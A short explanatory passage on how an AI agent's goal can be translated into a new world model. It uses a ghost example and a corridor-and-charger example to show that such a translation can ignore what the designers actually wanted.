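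The method always gives an answer, even when the old goal was about something that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent wants an undetectable ghost to be happy, and its new model has no ghosts. The best translation counts the ghostless house as half "happy ghost" and half "sad ghost", because favouring either state would make the translation fit the other worse. Every action then has the same value, so the goal no longer affects what the agent does. That seems sensible for ghosts, but it would be terrible if the new model had left out something real.

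The translation also depends only on how the two models behave, not on why anyone wanted the goal. Suppose the designers sent the agent to the right end because they believed its charger was there, but the charger is three steps from the left end. The agent should now stop at location 4, one step short of the right end. Neither model of the corridor includes a charger, so the agent can work out where to stop only if it also knows what its designers needed.
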